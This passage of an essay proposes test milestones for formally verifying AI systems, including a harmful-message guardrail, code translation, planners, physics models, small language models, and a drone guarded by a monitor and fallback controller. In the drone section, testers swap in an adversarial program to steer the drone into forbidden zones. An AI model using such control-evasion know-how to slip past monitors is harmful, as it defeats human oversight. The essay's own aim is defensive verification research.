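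To pass, a team should first freeze a guardrail that uses a transformer encoder of at least 20 million parameters. Outsiders then choose 1,000 harmful messages, and for at least half of them, the team must prove that the guardrail flags every string within three character edits of the message. A 60-character message has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ such variants, which would take about eight years to test at a thousand a second. The guardrail must also flag no more than 5% of a set of ordinary harmless messages. Some edits will make a harmful message harmless, and the guardrail will flag those variants too, but a safety filter can tolerate such false alarms.

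This would be a theorem about text, but it would cover misspellings, not new ways of phrasing a harmful request. Guardrails are small, but nobody has a formal specification of "harmful", so they are an awkward starting point for an agenda ordered by how easily results can be checked.

### Code translation on real projects

The specification for code translation is that the new program behaves like the old one on every input. If the model also produced a certificate, a separate program could check this. Serbanuta and colleagues obtained proofs for contest programs using similar tools, but those programs are short and self-contained, and the proofs compare each program with a specification instead of with another program.

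Functions in real projects often share memory. Suppose a C function writes a date into a fixed block of memory and returns the block's address, while the Rust translation returns a new piece of text each time. Any single call gives the same date in both languages. But in C, a second call overwrites the first date, so a program that requests two dates and then prints both will print the second date twice. A certificate that compares only the text returned by each call would miss this difference. The seminar's report lists certificates for program equivalence among the methods that don't yet scale.

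Outsiders could choose three widely used C projects of at least 10,000 lines each. The team passes if it translates at least 95% of the code in each, delivers certificates for the complete programs, and lists everything it assumes about outside libraries. The checker must also reject 100 translations in which the outsiders have planted errors. The team fails if anyone finds an input on which a certified translation behaves differently from the original. This is probably the closest of the six milestones to being reached.

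### A planner in a bounded environment

A verified planner should output only plans that obey the rules, and it should find a plan whenever one exists. If the environment has a fixed map, a known list of actions and a limit on plan length, an ordinary search program can guarantee both by trying every possible plan. The foundation model is then worth including only if it finds good plans faster than the search does.

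SEVerA broke no rules in its customer-service tests but completed only about half the tasks. The follow-up paper describes neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, which place neural networks inside an explicit control structure, such as "if the battery is low, return; otherwise, deliver". Researchers can then verify temporal-logic properties of the structure, including that a task eventually finishes. Zheng and colleagues still consider verified planners that use foundation models an open problem. The missing step is a method that proves both safety and task completion and still benefits from the model.

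For a fair test, another team would write the simulator and 1,000 hidden tasks. The planner must break no rule and complete at least 95% of the solvable tasks. Whenever it declares a task impossible, it must give a checkable proof that no plan exists. It must also take no more than half as long as a standard planning program. This seems achievable with existing techniques, although the time limit could well be the hardest part.

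### A scientific model that respects physics

Developers train a scientific foundation model on data from many physical systems and then adapt it to a particular one. The Shonan participants want to prove that such models respect physical invariants, which is surprisingly easy when the invariants are simple.

Suppose four sections of a closed pipe contain 3, 1, 0 and 0 litres of water, and a network predicts that they will soon contain 2.3, 1.4, 0.7 and 0 litres. The predicted total is 4.4 litres instead of 4. Subtracting an equal share of the error from each section, here 0.1 litres, restores the correct total, and this method works for any prediction by any network. But the last section now contains −0.1 litres, so the corrected prediction is physically impossible even though it conserves water.

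More sophisticated corrections have been published for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as today's temperature along a rod to tomorrow's. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, train a small added component that guarantees the conservation of linear and quadratic quantities, such as total mass and some forms of energy. They prove that the correction doesn't reduce the range of functions the operator can represent, and they report better accuracy. *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws* (2025) corrects the frequencies that make up a prediction, which improved results by up to 37.7% on six test problems.

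Conservation says little about accuracy, so bounds on the error are more valuable. Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. Take a cooling cup of tea whose temperature above the room's, *u*, obeys *u*′ = −*u*. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's prediction *v* never violates this equation by more than 0.01, and that its starting value is wrong by at most 0.001. The error at time *t* is then at most

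0.001*e*⁻ᵗ + 0.01(1 − *e*⁻ᵗ) ≤ 0.01.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) uses this kind of argument for a range of equations, including partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe changes in space and time. It bounds the violation of the equation, the starting error and the error at the edges of the region, then combines these bounds into one on the distance from the true solution. In a system that amplifies small differences, such as the weather, such a bound grows quickly with time.

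In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) instead bound the solution between two functions. For the tea, if *a* starts no higher than *u* and satisfies *a*′ ≤ −*a*, then *a* stays at or below *u*. A second function with the inequalities reversed stays at or above *u*. Interval arithmetic confirms the inequalities over whole stretches of time at once. Tanaka and Yatabe applied their method to ordinary differential equations, including some whose solutions grow to infinity in a finite time.

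These methods verify networks that solve particular equations. For larger models, checking each prediction may be more practical. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) certifies a prediction from any solver, neural or not, by bounding its error against the equation. The certificate accounts for rounding and can be computed without the network's weights. The paper contrasts this with propagating bounds through a neural operator, which requires the weights and bounds the network's possible outputs.

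No one appears to have proved a substantial physical property of a scientific foundation model itself. Checking the model's outputs could avoid the need for such a proof, provided that someone states the right equation and the error bounds are tight enough to be useful. A reasonable test would use a published foundation model and 1,000 new problems that outsiders choose for one stated equation. The system should certify an error of at most 5% for at least 90% of the problems, as well as conservation and the absence of negative amounts. Prediction and certification together must take less time than a conventional solver with the same accuracy, or there would be little reason to use the model. Passing this test seems plausible for well-behaved equations such as heat flow, but much less plausible for turbulence.

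### One property of a small open language model

Taylor Johnson's proposed targets, SmolLM2-135M and OLMo 2 1B, would test whether researchers can verify a model that writes text. Two 2026 papers on models about the size of SmolLM2-135M show how easily a claim of success could mislead.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the behaviour of the original GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, stays the same when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to ε. Its method can prove this for individual attention heads in the first layer. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that detect repeated words. With an ε of 0.0005, one of these heads provably kept attending most to the same word in all 60 test prompts, while the other did so in only one.

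Zhang and colleagues' results for the complete model are weaker. The method approximates the network by a linear function around one input, so it needs a limit on the approximation error. A formula gives a safe limit, but the reported runs instead use double an estimate from a sample of points. On a small four-layer network, the formula's limit was at least 75 times as large as this kind of estimate. Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, and they found no counterexample in 450 tests, but doubling an estimate from a sample doesn't prove that the error stays within it.

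The region is also too small to contain any text except the original prompt. By the paper's own calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Running the model on the original prompt would therefore show how it handles the only text in the region.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) avoided loose bounds by changing the model. He removed normalisation from a GPT-2-sized network, replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear function and swapped some attention heads for short programs. He then extracted a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and verified it on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. The proof also covers every small change to the final internal vector, which running the prompts could not establish.

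Somani states that he verified a modified artifact, not the original model, and he reports a counterexample outside the chosen prompts. For a very similar task, choosing a closing bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads, so the success with quotation marks may not generalize far.

Another useful property would be that a retrained model still behaves like its predecessor. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a statistical test of whether two weighted automata define the same distribution over texts to within a tolerance. Researchers would first have to convert both language models into automata, which they can't yet do at a realistic scale.

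The missing step is a sound proof that covers many different texts and every layer of an unmodified model. A suitable property to prove would be that SmolLM2, when it always chooses the most probable token, copies the correct destination from a delivery request into a command. The requests should come from a published grammar with at least 10¹⁵ sentences, so that testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. The proof must cover the tokenizer and the arithmetic of the deployed model, and a separate program must check the proof. A copy of the model with random weights must fail to satisfy the property, which rules out properties that hold regardless of what the model has learned.

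The team may fine-tune the model first, as long as it publishes the new weights. It should then prove the same property for OLMo 2 1B, which is about seven times as large, using no more than ten times the computing time. Meeting both conditions would be strong evidence that the method scales, but even the first looks distant at present.

### A complete system in a constrained domain

The specification for the delivery drone could require that it never enter a no-fly zone, whatever the language model outputs, and that it complete most deliveries. The method would combine output checks, component contracts and a monitor that can switch to a verified fallback controller. The nearest results are the closed-loop proofs about small braking and taxiing systems, which replace the camera with a model of it. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that analyse machines with neural controllers.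 The follow-up paper suggests, as a research objective, extending such competitions to contracts and interventions by monitors.

The team would publish its proofs and assumptions, and outsiders would try to break them. They could replace the language model with a program designed to steer the drone into a no-fly zone. The drone should also complete 30,000 flights in a new town without entering a no-fly zone, which is about the number needed to support a limit of one violation per 10,000 flights. At 100 flights a day, this would take 300 days. The drone must complete at least 90% of feasible deliveries, and the team must be able to install a new language model without redoing any of the other proofs.

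A drone system that only has to avoid fixed zones could plausibly pass. If the specification also forbids landing near a person, a justified contract for perception is still missing.

The table summarises the six milestones, with shortened versions of the suggested criteria.

| Milestone | Method | Nearest result | Missing step | Suggested pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with its encoder | Bounds on the effect of edits to the text | Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step | Useful bounds through the tokenizer and attention | All strings within three edits proved for half of 1,000 messages; at most 5% false alarms |
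| Code translation | Certificates of equivalence | Proofs about short contest programs | Shared memory and libraries | Three projects of 10,000 lines; all 100 planted errors rejected |
| Planner | Plan checking with a search fallback | Agents that break no rules but finish half their tasks | Safety and completion together, with a benefit from the model | 95% of solvable hidden tasks, in half the usual time |
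| Scientific model | Corrections and error certificates | Bounds for particular equations and single predictions | Tight bounds for a foundation model's predictions | 5% error certified for 90% of new problems, faster than a conventional solver |
| Small language model | Sound bounds or a proof based on the model's structure | Somani's modified circuit on 1,280 prompts | Many texts and every layer of an unmodified model | One property on 10¹⁵ inputs, then again on OLMo 2 1B |
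| Complete system | Contracts, monitor and fallback | Small closed loops with a modelled camera | A justified perception contract | 30,000 flights without a violation; 90% of deliveries completed |

### What AI-written proofs could bring forward

AI-written proofs should help most with code translation, where most of the remaining work is finding invariants and writing the proof. They should also help with the planner's checker and the drone's monitor, which are ordinary programs.

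For scientific models, AI could prove general theorems that bound a prediction's error when the prediction only slightly violates a chosen equation. Each theorem would apply to many predictions, but it would not tighten a loose bound or show that the equation describes the real system.

The guardrail and the small language model would benefit less. AI agents can write better verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, and they might find regularities in a network that people have missed. But a proof assistant can't supply a definition of "harmful", and faster proof writing doesn't help if no short proof exists. A proof assistant also can't establish the drone's perception contract, because that depends on how a camera behaves in the world.

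In the seminar's report, Zheng and colleagues also note that researchers would like to train models on feedback from verifiers, but this feedback is usually sparse and binary. When a proof fails, the feedback doesn't show whether it was close. They add that nobody understands well why a model's proposed invariants work for some problems and not for others, so success on one collection of programs is a poor predictor of success on another.

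### Results that would only look like progress

A system can satisfy a guarantee and still be useless. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of an encoder that turns every text into the same vector. Its output stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, but also when someone adds "not". The paper therefore measures the largest change caused by edits that keep the meaning and the smallest change caused by edits that alter it. A robustness result is informative only if the second change is clearly larger than the first.

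A proof that a grammar keeps a model's output well formed isn't a step towards verifying what the model has learned, because the proof also holds for a model with random weights.

A verification claim can also mislead when the proof covers only a few inputs. A team that proves a property of SmolLM2 for twenty prompts has a valid theorem, but it could have got the same answer by running the model on those prompts. The team might still announce that it had formally verified a language model with 135 million parameters.

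Cryptographic proofs are perhaps the easiest to misread, because they already exist for very large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a supplier computed an output with the weights it had committed to, for models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. For GPT-2, producing the proof took 28 seconds and checking it took 0.16 seconds. To save time on larger models, the method can check only a random sample of the computation. In one test on TinyLlama, it checked the first and last parts and five of the 45 between them, which took 22% of the work of a full check. If exactly one of those 45 parts were wrong, a sample of five would catch it only 11% of the time.

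Such a proof could help a customer confirm that a hosted model is the verified one, but it doesn't show that the output is correct. If the committed model sends the drone to the school by mistake, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the model produced that output.
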